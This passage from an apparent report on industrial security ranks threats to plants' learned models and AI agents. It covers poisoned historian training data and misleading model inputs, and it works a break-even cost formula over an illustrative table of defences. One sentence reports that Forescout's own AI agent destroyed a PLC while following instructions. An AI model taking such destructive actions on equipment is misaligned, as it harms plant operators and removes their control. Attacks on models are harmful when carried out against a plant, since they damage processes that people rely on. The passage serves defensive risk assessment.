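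The third row would include a plant that mixes medicines, where a small error could spoil many batches before anyone found it. The case in the fifth row is probably still uncommon. The IEEE Computer Society describes most industrial agents as being in an early phase, in which they monitor equipment and flag anomalies for people to review. That description covers only agents, and a plant without agents can still have an older kind of learned controller in its control loop.

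Plants that share a vendor's model need more caution than the table suggests, because attacking the shared model may be worth the effort even if attacking any one plant is not.

### Ranking threats that nobody has observed

Analysts often rank threats by how many times they have happened. This works for exposed PLCs, but it would put every attack on a learned model at the bottom, however serious the consequences. Success in a laboratory also doesn't show that an attack is likely at a real plant. In many of the experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector or a position inside the control network, so an analyst should check whether an attacker could get either at the plant being assessed.

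Forescout recommends ranking industrial vulnerabilities by whether attackers can reach the device, how easily they can exploit the vulnerability and how that would affect the process. The same criteria suit attacks on models. Reach and process impact change when engineers change the plant, but exploitation can become easier even without such changes, so Forescout advises against dismissing a weakness just because it is hard to exploit today.

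An analyst can avoid guessing an exact probability by calculating how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost of the defence ÷ (loss from one attack × share of those attacks that the defence stops)

Suppose a successful attack on the water tank would cost the utility $500,000. The other figures in the table are invented too, and each row covers a different attack.

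| Defence | Attack it addresses | Yearly cost | Share stopped | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the PLC off the public internet | Commands from outside | $1,000 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Second level sensor | False level reports | $2,000 | 80% | 0.5% |
| Signed and versioned training data | Altered historian records | $5,000 | 50% | 2% |
| Adversarial training | Misleading inputs to the model | $60,000 | 20% | 60% |

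The first defence is clearly worth buying, because after the July attacks few people would put the risk to an exposed controller below 0.2% a year. Adversarial training is a poor purchase for this utility, because nobody could reasonably claim a 60% chance of an attack that has no confirmed precedent. It might be worth buying for a refinery. If a successful attack there would cost $500 million and the defence cost the same as it does for the utility, the break-even probability would fall to 0.06%.

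The two middle rows are harder to decide, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk is above or below the line. It helps to consider that the defences also protect against ordinary faults. A second level sensor reveals a failed one, and versioned records let engineers undo a mislabelled export or a bad cleaning script. Either benefit could justify the cost even if no attacker appeared. The hard limit at the pump also protects against ordinary faults. Forescout, whose own AI destroyed a PLC while following instructions, considers an authorised agent's mistake a more immediate risk than an agent that decides to attack.

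Rankings like these need a date and a list of events that would change them. The whole group should move up if an attack on a learned model is confirmed at any plant, if someone repeats Forescout's test at a tenth of the price and without the expert, or if someone decides to let an agent write to equipment that it could previously only read. A plant that keeps no log of its model's inputs and outputs could easily mistake the first attack on the model for drift.
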